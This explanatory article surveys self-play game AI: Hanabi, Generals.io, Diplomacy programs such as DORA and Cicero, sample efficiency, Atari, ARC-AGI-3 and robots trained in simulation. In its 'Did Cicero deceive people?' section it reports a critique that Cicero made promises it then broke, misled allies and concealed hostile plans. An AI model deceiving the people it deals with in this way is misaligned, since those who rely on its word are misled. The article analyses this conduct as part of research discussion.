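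Hanabi is fully cooperative. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints, trying to play cards in the right order for a maximum score of 25. With search, Ataraxos averaged these scores over 10,000 games each:

| Players | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 78% |
| 3 | 24.86 | 90% |
| 4 | 24.85 | 88% |
| 5 | 24.41 | 58% |

These are record scores for programs, but every player was a copy of Ataraxos. The copies shared conventions, which in Hanabi can give a hint a second meaning, so the scores don't show how well Ataraxos would play with people or with a separately trained program.

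Other researchers have beaten top humans at Fog of War chess by improving the search itself. The game has a great deal of hidden information because players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) reports the first superhuman program for it.

### Generals.io: starting close together

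Generals.io is closer to StarCraft II. Two players expand their armies across a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares and try to capture each other's base, called the general. They see only their own squares and those next to them, plus a scoreboard of each side's total land and soldiers. Both move at the same time, once every half second.

Straka and colleagues rewarded their program only for winning. In a normal game the bases are at least 17 steps apart, and a program that moves at random almost never captures one, so it gets almost no wins to learn from. In a simplified case where an army takes each step in one of four random directions, it would march straight to a base two steps away one time in 16, but to a base 17 steps away only one time in 17 billion.

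The team solved this with a curriculum, a series of tasks that gradually become harder. The bases started 2–6 steps apart, and the distance then increased to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28 steps. The program moved to the next stage once it won 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random.

Human games served a similar purpose for AlphaStar. The curriculum also required some human insight, but it contained no information about how to play. It left the reward unchanged, which avoided the risks of reward shaping.

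Straka and colleagues also trained their program without a league. It played only against its latest version, and the main safeguard against narrow strategies was a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. For games against people, they averaged the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 training iterations. From iteration 4,000 onwards, the averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint, by 65 Elo points on average. The researchers suspect that averaging, like a league, preserves skills against older strategies that the latest version no longer meets.

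The program trained for seven days on four GPUs, then spent two months on the public one-against-one ladder, where it ranked first in all ten weekly standings. By late September 2026, it had a 189–67 record against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever. Its 32–18 record against the other top human, shimatetsu, is weaker evidence that it is the better player, because an equally strong player would do at least that well about 3% of the time.

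The program never changed during these games, and recordings of the games were public, so regular opponents could look for weaknesses. The dispute over AlphaStar's clicking speed hardly applies here, because no player can move more than twice a second. But a human has to find each move within half a second, while the program needed about 32 milliseconds on a laptop.

### Faster simulators

Two of the three researchers had built an earlier Generals.io program that used imitation learning, shaped rewards and a small group of training opponents. That program only reached the top 25, and the new one beat it 22–1. The new program also had a different network and far more training, so the comparison doesn't prove that those additions were useless.

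The extra practice was possible because of a new simulator:

| Simulator | Hardware | Turns per second |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 64-thread CPU node | 8,800 |
| New version | The same CPU node | 684,000 |
| New version | One H200 GPU | 42.8 million |

Better software made the simulator about 78 times faster, and moving it to a GPU made it about 63 times faster again. The final program trained on roughly 40 billion turns, which the earlier simulator would have taken about 52 days to compute. The new one could compute them in 16 minutes at full speed. Training ran fewer games at a time, which is less efficient, but simulation should still have taken about an hour of the week. Almost all the rest was spent running and training the network.

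OpenAI could not easily rewrite Dota 2 this way. A rewritten game can also contain mistakes that a program would learn to exploit. Straka and colleagues checked theirs by replaying 10,000 recorded human and computer games, and every square matched the real game after every turn.

### How far the results reach

Leagues and human games are therefore not always necessary, even in long games with a lot of hidden information. A self-play game of Stratego took about 1,300 moves, longer than a game of Generals.io but far shorter than one of Dota 2.

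Generals.io is also far simpler than StarCraft II, with a single kind of soldier and at most 4,761 possible actions per turn. Starting the bases close together would probably help less in StarCraft II, because players would still have to learn to gather resources and build an army. Nobody has shown that the method used for Generals.io could replace AlphaStar's human data.

Both games also have fixed rules that a computer can run exactly and very quickly. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators". All the results against humans come from two-player zero-sum games, where a copy of the program is a reasonable stand-in for any opponent. The Generals.io simulator also supports team games and free-for-alls, but Straka and colleagues have so far trained their program only for one-on-one play.

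## Diplomacy: when the other players are people

A program playing Stratego or Generals.io only has to beat its opponent, but in the board game Diplomacy it also needs help from players it is competing with. Self-play doesn't teach it how people expect to cooperate. Researchers at Meta built three programs for the game in 2021 and 2022. DORA learned entirely from self-play and beat top humans in a two-player version, but it was mediocre in the full seven-player game. Its successors, Diplodocus and Cicero, used records of human games to keep self-play close to human habits, and both ranked near the top against people.

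### Orders that have to match

Seven players compete on a map of Europe with 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres. Each starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. If the survivors agree to a draw, each one's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Players with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The average score is always one seventh, or 14.3%.

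Each turn, players secretly write one order for each of their units, then reveal the orders together. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring location, carry an army across water or support another unit. All units are equally strong, so a lone attack on an occupied location fails, but an attack with one support beats a defender with none.

A unit can support another player's move, but the support counts only if it exactly matches the move that player ordered. If an Italian army attacks Trieste from Venice, a German army in Tyrolia can support that attack. If the Italian army goes somewhere else, the German order is wasted.

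In the standard game, players negotiate in private before each turn, and nothing binds them to their promises. In the "no-press" version, which DORA and Diplodocus played, players can't send messages and can signal their intentions only through their orders.

### Two ways to share the work

Suppose two allies can capture a location only if one attacks and the other supports. Each scores 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail.

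| | Eastern player supports | Eastern player attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Western player attacks | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Western player supports | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in MacQueen and Wright's matching game, there are two equilibria. A group can settle on having either the western or the eastern player attack, but two players from groups with different conventions fail at every joint attack.

If a fraction *x* of the players follow the first convention, a newcomer scores *x* on average by following it too and 1 - *x* by following the other. The better choice is whatever most people already do, and a program can't learn what that is by playing against copies of itself. A real game also involves many such choices. If two groups each settled ten of them by tossing coins, they would agree on all ten only one time in 1,024.

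### DORA with two players

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained DORA in a loop much like AlphaZero's. Because all players move at once, they replaced the tree search with a calculation that looks one turn ahead:

1. A policy network suggests 50 plausible sets of orders for each player.
2. A value network estimates the result of combining one player's orders with another's.
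3. Regret matching, the learning rule from poker, finds an approximate equilibrium among the suggestions, and DORA draws its orders from it.
4. Training moves the policy network towards that equilibrium and the value network towards its expected result.

The first step is difficult because a player often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders. In one game against a human, an early version played France and moved an army next to Austria's centres. Austria had over four million legal sets of orders, and only two would dislodge the army and cut off its retreat to the east. Human players spotted these quickly, but the network's candidates included neither, so the program evaluated its army as safe.

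The team therefore had DORA take a promising set of orders, randomly change the orders of a few neighbouring units, and add the best of about 1,000 such variants to its suggestions. This raised the program's Elo rating from 927 to 1,023, whereas trying completely random orders raised it only to 956.

DORA first learned a two-player version of Diplomacy, to which the minimax guarantee applies, with France against Austria on the full map. It trained without human games or shaped rewards. Five leading players, including the top-ranked one, practiced as much as they wanted and then played 26 games against it. DORA won 87% of the games, or 78% after an adjustment for luck in its own random choices.

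Bakhtin and colleagues then froze DORA and trained an exploiter against it, starting from DORA's networks. The exploiter won 90.5% of games, or 85.8% when DORA also searched for extra variants during play. Unlike a human player, the exploiter could calculate DORA's probabilities before choosing its own orders. Even so, DORA, like KataGo, was far from an equilibrium strategy and still beat the best people.

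### DORA with seven

Diplomacy has seven players, so the team tested how one program did in games with six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, imitates human play and improves on it by looking one turn ahead.

| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

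Weakness alone doesn't explain DORA's results, because SearchBot scored almost nothing when it played against six copies of DORA. The two runs of DORA are stronger evidence. They differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other, and a difference in strength could explain only one of those scores. Each run had apparently settled on its own conventions, so its copies could work together, but an outsider's support orders didn't match anyone's attacks. Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player poker without needing such cooperation.

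Conventions don't explain all of DORA's trouble with people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, retrained it and entered it in a tournament against humans, where its average score was 13%. Three expert players reviewed some of its games without knowing which program they were watching. They criticised its failure to cooperate, its poor defence and what one called "easily avoidable blunders even when working alone". Seven-player training took so much computation that the 2021 team had used a smaller network than for two players, which may have contributed to these weaknesses.

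Starting from human play and then continuing with self-play worked at first, but the benefit faded with more training. One program started from networks trained on human games and kept using the original human-trained network to suggest orders during training. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates but only 28.4% after 300,000, because the extra training taught it to play with copies of itself at the expense of playing with anyone else. When self-play could also change the suggestions, the score after 300,000 updates was 18.6%.

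### Strangers in the kitchen

The same failure appears in fully cooperative games. In Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and must divide the work of making and serving soup. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that programs trained by self-play worked very well with copies of themselves but much less well with people. A program trained with an imitation of human players worked better with people.

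In the card game Hanabi, self-play programs likewise often do badly with separately trained partners.

Some methods reduce this problem without human data. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) explain one of them, other-play, with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Matching on any of the first nine earns both players 1, matching on the tenth earns them 0.9, and failing to match earns nothing. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained programs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Other-play shuffles the labels of equivalent options during training, so a program can't rely on an arbitrary choice among them. It learns to choose the tenth lever, the only one with a different reward, and always earns 0.9 with another program trained the same way. In Hanabi, the method shuffles the colours of the cards.

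In Overcooked, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) instead trained many self-play programs, kept copies from early, middle and late in training, and then trained a new program to work with all of them. After training with partners of varied habits and skill, it cooperated better with people than an ordinary self-play program did.

These methods remove arbitrary habits from a program's play, but they can't teach it the ones people already have. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play Hanabi with a program trained by other-play and with one that followed hand-written rules. The scores were similar, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner. Bakhtin and colleagues write that such methods have worked in simplified settings but have yet to compete with humans in large cooperative games. Language is their clearest example, since a program that learned to communicate only with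 copies of itself would almost certainly not invent English.

### Rewarding play that people would recognise

The remedy that Meta adopted, called piKL, lets a program look for better moves but charges it for departing from human behaviour. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* defines the quantity that each player maximises as

U = expected reward - λ × D,

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from AlphaStar's penalty, with the two sets of probabilities swapped:

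D = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / h(a)), summed over all actions a.

As before, p(a) comes from the program and h(a) from a policy that imitates humans. The constant λ sets how much a departure costs. If q(a) is the expected score from action *a*, the best policy is proportional to

h(a) × e^(q(a) / λ).

In an invented example, a player can support an ally in the usual way, support the ally in an unusual way that would work just as well if the ally expected it, or attack the ally.

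| Action | Human probability | Expected score | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual support | 80% | 0.20 | 71.2% | 2.8% |
| Unusual support | 1% | 0.20 | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| Attack | 19% | 0.25 | 27.9% | 97.2% |

Attacking every time would earn 0.25, but its divergence is log(1 / 0.19), or 1.66. With λ at 0.1, the penalty leaves 0.25 - 0.1 × 1.66 = 0.08, less than the 0.21 from copying people. With λ at 0.01, always attacking is worth 0.23 after the penalty, so the program nearly always attacks.

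In both columns the usual support remains 80 times as likely as the unusual one. The two are equally good moves, so ordinary self-play may settle on the unusual one by chance. The penalty makes the program favour the one people usually choose, even when λ is small enough to let it attack whenever attacking is to its advantage.

The expected scores depend on what the other players do, so piKL repeats the calculation for every player. Each player's policy responds to the others' while staying close to human play, and piKL averages the policies over all rounds of the calculation.

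Looking ahead can also improve predictions of human moves, because people plan too. In chess, a program that imitated players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves. Adding a short search that stayed close to the imitation raised this to 54.3%, and such searches also made the program much stronger. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ at 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against it. With λ at 0.001, piKL scored about 5% more than a search with no penalty, so staying somewhat closer to human play made the program stronger. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

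### Diplodocus: expecting ordinary people

Diplodocus applies piKL during self-play as well as in games. Its human-like reference policy came from about 46,000 online games and stayed fixed throughout training so that the program could not drift away from human conventions.

A single λ would imply that all players are equally ready to depart from habit. When Diplodocus predicts what players will do in a game, it instead draws λ from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, so some modeled players follow habit closely and others look harder for the best move. It then chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001, so it can predict human-like play from others without limiting itself to what a typical human would do. On the first turn it uses higher values of λ so that its openings are varied and familiar.

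*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a similar mixture to model people of different skill levels, then trains a partner to work well with them. Training also penalizes the partner for departing from human play, which keeps it from replacing human conventions with its own.

In the 2022 tournament, 62 people played 200 games of no-press Diplomacy. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. The people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour so that they had no financial reason to collude. The ranking covers the 43 participants, including the programs, that played at least five games.

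| Program | Average score, ± one standard error | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The two versions of Diplodocus differed in the values of λ used in training. BRBot had learned the best reply to a pure imitation of humans. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, a program trained this way relies too much on the imitation making mistakes that real people are less likely to make.

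The tournament results suggest that Diplodocus played at expert level. They can't show that it was better than the best people, because the second-ranked player, a human, averaged 25% with a standard error of 6%. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer.

All three expert reviewers chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and as the one they'd most like as an ally, but they disagreed sharply about which version. Two thought Diplodocus-Low was very strong, while the third called it "very weak" and said it neglected its own position for risky adventures.

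### Cicero: negotiating in words

Cicero played the standard game, in which people spend most of their time negotiating. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero combined a language model, a network trained to produce text, with a planner based on piKL.

The data came from 125,261 games on the website webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of them included conversation, with 12.9 million messages in total. A language model trained to imitate these messages could sound like a player, but its messages would not necessarily fit a good plan. The team therefore trained the model to write each message to match an intent, a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it was addressing. If the intent was to move into Bulgaria with Austria's help, Cicero might ask Austria for support there.

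The original messages had no such labels, so a second model inferred them. It learned to predict orders from conversations, using only games in which the players seemed to be telling the truth. It then labelled every message with the orders the two players would probably have given if the conversation had ended there.

During a game, Cicero repeated these steps every time it sent or received a message:

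1. It predicted every player's orders from the board and the conversations, using piKL.
2. It chose its own best reply, with a small penalty for orders that didn't fit what people would do after such a conversation.
3. It chose orders for the other player that would help Cicero and that the player might plausibly agree to.
4. The language model wrote a message to match, and a series of filters checked it.

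When a player promised certain orders, Cicero predicted them as more likely, but piKL also factored in whether the player would gain by breaking the promise. Cicero had no separate component for detecting lies. In one test position, Cicero was fighting England and proposed a truce. When England agreed, Cicero pulled back its fleet and began to move its armies away from the coast. When England instead offered to withdraw only if Cicero abandoned two important positions, Cicero pulled back the fleet but kept its armies in place to defend.

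Self-play trained the network that Cicero used to judge positions, but the simulated players never talked, because generating millions of conversations would have taken too much computation. Training instead used a model that jointly imitated all the players' orders in human games. People who have negotiated tend to give orders that fit together, so the records of those games already reflected much of the effect of talking.

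Experts judged messages in 126 situations before any filtering. With no information about the board or the plan, the language model's messages were consistent with the board 62% of the time. With both, this rose to 87%, and 93% of the messages were consistent with the plan. The filters then looked for the remaining problems:

- Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test.
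- Another filter removed messages that contradicted the intent. It caught about 65% of them.
- A third rejected messages that would hurt Cicero's position, for example by telling a player where it planned to attack.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods, sending 5,277 messages to 82 different opponents. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. Part of that gap arose because any points Cicero won lowered the average of the other six players. Its score was about 1.8 times the 14.3% that each player would get from an equal split. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five.

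The league did not tell players in those games that they were facing a program. No player said during a game that they thought so, although one later suspected that an account was a bot. Bakhtin and colleagues think the short negotiations helped Cicero, because people in a hurry also send messages that don't quite make sense.

The league results don't show how much Cicero's success depended on conversation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games with people. Cicero consistently outplayed the human players, but the researchers attributed this mainly to its tactics and found that its ability to persuade and deceive was limited.

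### Did Cicero deceive people?

Lying is legal and common in Diplomacy. Meta's team said it had controlled Cicero's messages so that they were "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". It did this mainly by basing each message on the orders Cicero planned, at the time of writing, to give that turn.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI deception*, argue that Cicero's game records contradict this description. In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England protection if anyone entered the North Sea, and told Germany that England trusted it. They also describe Cicero breaking alliances that were no longer useful.

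Some of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Cicero recalculated its plan after every message, so it could offer support that it planned to give and then attack a few minutes later. A player who had relied on the offer would still be misled. The third filter also made Cicero more likely to conceal hostile plans, even if everything it said was true.

The safeguard also had a gap, because Cicero's planner chose orders only for the current turn. The intents for later turns came from a model that imitated people, so a promise about next year wasn't based on any plan of Cicero's. The criticism therefore convincingly describes how Cicero treated its partners, but the evidence doesn't establish a lasting strategy of deceit. The planner did not consider how a message would affect its relationships later in the game.

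### Language models without special training

Cicero needed a large collection of Diplomacy games and a purpose-built planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game, including negotiation, with no Diplomacy training. Even a fairly small model, with 24 billion parameters, could finish games reliably, and larger models usually played better.

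These models were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they can negotiate in English and follow many human expectations from the start. DORA learned to do neither through self-play from scratch. But the models mostly played one another, and DORA's results among its own copies show that such games reveal little about play with people.

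## How much practice the programs needed compared with people

Most of the programs described so far needed far more practice than any person could get, though language models can play Diplomacy without practising it. AlphaZero, for example, played 21 million games of Go. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many.

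### Counting in lifetimes

A rough estimate of a professional's lifetime practice lets us compare the other programs on the same scale. A board game professional who plays five full games every day for 30 years plays 5 × 365 × 30 = 54,750 games. A video game professional who plays eight hours a day for 30 years plays the equivalent of ten years without a break. Both schedules are heavier than a realistic one, so the comparison favors the programs.

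| Program | Practice | Professional lifetimes | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, shorter run | 4.9 million games | 90 | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, longer run | 29 million games | 530 | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 800 | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games | 440 | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 380 | 34 hours |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | Up to 200 years per program | Up to 20 | 14 days |
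| AlphaStar, October 2019 | About 1,900 years per program | 190 | 44 days |
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years | 4,500 | 10 months |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | 163 million games | 3,000 | 1 week |
| Generals.io program | About 630 years | 63 | 1 week |

Two of these figures are estimates. AlphaStar's October version ran 16,000 matches at a time for each program over 44 days, which is about 1,900 years of play if the matches ran at normal speed. The Generals.io program trained on about 40 billion turns, which would take about 630 years at the half second a turn lasts when people play. AlphaStar also studied 971,000 human games, which would take about 18 years to watch at ten minutes each.

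The table overstates the human advantage in some ways. Most of these programs ended up stronger than any person, so part of their practice went into skill that no professional has. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee halfway through its shorter run, after about 2.5 million games if it played at a steady rate, which is 45 lifetimes of play rather than the 90 for the full run. Professionals also learn from teachers, books and other people's games, whereas AlphaGo Zero had to rediscover the standard corner sequences. Even after allowing generously for these differences, the programs needed tens or hundreds of times as much play.

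### Practice, computation and elapsed time

AlphaZero's chess training took only nine hours because thousands of chips worked in parallel. In that time it played 44 million games against itself. More chips can shorten the training time without reducing the number of games or the total computation.

A program can also play more games than another while using less computation. Ataraxos played nearly four times as many games as AlphaZero did in chess, yet Sokota and colleagues trained it on 16 GPUs for a few thousand dollars. In Generals.io, Straka and colleagues halved the computation for each training iteration by training on only the most surprising moves, as the Ataraxos team had done, but the program still had to play all the games.

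Whether poor sample efficiency matters therefore depends on how long practice takes and how much it costs. At full speed, the Generals.io simulator could compute the program's 630 years of play in 16 minutes. If the game could run only at normal speed, on machines that cost $1 an hour, the same practice would cost more than $5.5 million, not counting the cost of training the program on it. A robot has to practise at roughly normal speed, and it also wears out.

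### Two hours of Atari

Atari games allow a more direct comparison, because a program and a person can each start an unfamiliar game and practise for the same time. They are single-player games, so they test reinforcement learning in general rather than self-play. The standard test, Atari 100k, allows a program 100,000 steps, or just under two hours at normal speed, in each of 26 games. The professional tester whose scores serve as the human standard also had two hours to practise.

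Under these conditions, MuZero's median human-normalised score was only 23%, where 100% matches the tester's score. With far more practice, it had reached roughly 2,000% on a larger set of games. Ye and colleagues modified it in three ways and called the result EfficientZero.

EfficientZero's most important change was to encode the screen that actually came next and train the model's predicted hidden state to match it. MuZero's training makes no such comparison. A hidden state contains hundreds of numbers, while a reward is only one, so the model gets much more feedback from each step of play. Without this change, EfficientZero's mean score fell from 194% to 88% and its median from 109% to 34%. The predicted states also held more information about the screen, since a decoder could turn them back into recognisable images only with this change.

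EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each one. If the ball in Pong is heading past a paddle that isn't moving, the player will clearly lose a point soon, but it is hard to tell on exactly which step. MuZero has to predict the step, and these errors build up as it searches further ahead. Predicting the total avoids this problem. Without this change, the mean score was 148% and the median 55%.

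EfficientZero's remaining change corrects for old data. With only two hours of play, the program has to keep reusing games from when it was much weaker, and the rewards it earned then are a poor guide to what it could earn now. For older games, it therefore counts fewer of the recorded rewards and estimates the rest by running a new search with its current networks from the point where it stops counting. Without this correction, the mean score was about 147% and the median 84%.

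Two years later, *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) described BBF, a program that reached a similar level without tree search. BBF estimates the value of each available action directly, using a much larger network than earlier programs of this kind.

| Program, after two hours per game | Mean | Median | Games above the human tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56% | 23% | 5 of 26 |
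| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% | 14 of 26 |
| BBF | 225% | 92% | 12 of 26 |

(Ye and colleagues also give slightly different averages for EfficientZero, a mean of 190% and a median of 116%.)

When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of the program that BBF was based on without making other changes, its performance collapsed. BBF makes eight learning updates for every step of play, whereas DQN, DeepMind's Atari program of 2015, made one update for every four steps. So much repetition can make a network fit its earliest experience too closely. Every 40,000 updates, BBF therefore resets part of its network to random values, moves the rest halfway towards random values, and relearns from its stored play. Like EfficientZero, it also learns to predict its own later internal states, and its score dropped substantially without this prediction task.

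The means make both programs look better than they were. In Breakout, EfficientZero scored 414 to the tester's 30.5, or over 1,400% on the normalised scale. Breakout and one other game, Demon Attack, account for 82 of the 194 percentage points in its mean. In Private Eye, it scored 97 and the tester scored 69,571. Averaging only the middle half of the results gives 102% for EfficientZero and 105% for BBF, so both were about as good as the tester overall, with large differences from game to game.

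This was still a large improvement in sample efficiency. DQN needed about 925 hours of play per game to reach a mean of 220% and a median of 96%. Some of the reduction in practice came from extra computation. BBF took ten hours on half a GPU to learn from two hours of play, and EfficientZero took about eight and a half hours on four GPUs and 512 processor cores. To check that they had not simply tuned BBF to the 26 games, Schwarzer and colleagues tested it on 29 other, harder Atari games, where it again roughly matched DQN with a five-hundredth of the practice.

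### What people know before they start

Even with equal practice, the human tester had an advantage from having played other games and spent a lifetime among physical objects. A person who sees Breakout for the first time expects the ball to bounce and quickly guesses that the bricks are targets. EfficientZero and BBF started with random network weights and had to learn even that the ball was worth following.

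Dubey and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a simple platform game, then altered its graphics, for example by disguising the objects, so that players could no longer rely on how things looked. People finished the original in about two minutes but took more than twenty when some of the familiar clues were removed.

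Prior knowledge therefore seems to account for much of the human advantage in games like this. The advantage is real, since people don't have to relearn how objects behave before trying a new game. But it means that the difference in how much practice people and programs need is weaker evidence than it appears of how well they learn from the same starting point.

### Unfamiliar games, scored on the number of moves

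ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, limits the role of prior knowledge in another way. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers allowed only knowledge that practically everyone has, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Most of the games are private, so a program can't play them millions of times beforehand, the way AlphaZero did with chess.

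The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If a typical successful first-time human player completes a level in *h* actions and the program takes *a*, the program's score for that level is

S = (h / a)²,

up to a cap slightly above the human level. If the human needs 10 actions, a program that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In official tests, a model has to stop after five times the human number of actions.

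Most self-play programs started with a kind of trial and error that is nearly useless in these games. Apart from some easy opening levels, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The winning program in a 2025 preview competition used reinforcement learning to learn which actions changed the screen, then tried as many of them as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

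The Foundation reports that humans can solve all the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them completed every level. The human standard for a level includes only people who finished it. A score of 100% therefore represents a fairly good player with no practice. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

Language models improved quickly on this test. When it came out in March 2026, the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, up from the previous record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

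Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness (the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves). As of early October 2026, no higher score appears to have been published with either harness. The standard harness lets a model keep notes from one move to the next. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none.

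OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept that reasoning and summarised older material, the model scored 38.3%. Its official score was 7.8%, but tripling to 38.3% would mean starting near 13%, so the 7.8% and 38.3% scores may not cover the same games.

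The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts general settings if they are available to all of a provider's customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, but the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because a human player doesn't forget the reasons for each move after making it.

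The way a game is presented also affects how programs compare with people. In an experiment described in *DiG-bench* (2026), researchers rebuilt the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text instead of coloured grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, completed every level and no longer needed more steps than people. This suggests that people's original advantage came partly from their familiarity with visual space. The evidence is limited because the experiment covered only five games and some of the spatial puzzles had no exact equivalent in text.

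### Practice before the first move

Astra needed about as few actions as people did on games it had apparently never seen. AlphaZero and MuZero could not have done this, but they learned from scratch, while Astra had been pretrained on human writing that included descriptions of games and puzzles. Pretraining makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, since both have prior knowledge, but it also makes it much harder to measure how much practice Astra had.

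Some of the earlier practice may have been specific to the benchmark being tested. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could repeatedly have a model invent puzzles similar to those in a benchmark, solve them, check the answers mechanically and train on the successful reasoning. It believes that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that used the correct code for the puzzles' colours without being told it.

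Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that training on similar games is a plausible reason for the model's sudden improvement. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, and did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results fit The Decoder's explanation but don't prove it, and Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

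ARC-AGI-3 also counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Astra came close to human efficiency in the number of moves, but its run on the standard harness cost $26,000 for 55 games, or about $470 each. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. That is at most about $21 per game, less than a twentieth of what Astra's run cost.

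## Robots trained in simulation

Because robots practise slowly and can break, builders usually train a policy in a simulator and then run it on the real robot. Unlike a simulated game of Go or Stratego, a simulated robot only approximates the real one. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

Much of the evidence on robots trained in simulation comes from a robot hand that turns a Rubik's Cube, a racing drone called Swift and a table tennis robot called Ace. None of them trained against copies of itself, so they did not use self-play in the strict sense. Simulators gave them plentiful practice, as self-play does, but with no guarantee that the simulation was exact.

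### The case for simulated practice

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy trained for about 13,000 simulated years. A thousand real hands running day and night would have needed 13 years to match that, and they would have kept breaking. The OpenAI team had to redesign parts of the real hand because the cords that move its fingers wore out, and even testing was so expensive that each policy got only ten trials on the hardware.

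A simulator also provides the exact position of every object. During training, the hand's value network received the cube's true position, while the policy received only noisy measurements like those it would get in reality. AlphaStar's value network had a similar advantage because it received both players' observations.

### Where simulators go wrong

Contact between objects is difficult to simulate because small details of shape and friction determine whether an object slips or jams. When OpenAI built its simulated Rubik's Cube out of perfectly cubic pieces, the faces turned only if they were almost exactly aligned. Real cubes tolerate some misalignment, so the team bevelled the edges of the simulated pieces by 1.4 millimetres.

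Delays matter most in fast tasks. Ace's cameras take about 10 milliseconds to locate the ball, and at 20 metres per second the ball travels 20 centimetres in that time. A policy trained without the delay would swing at a place the ball had already left.

Sensors also make errors that depend on what the robot is doing. Swift's camera images blur when it flies fast, so its estimate of its position drifts.

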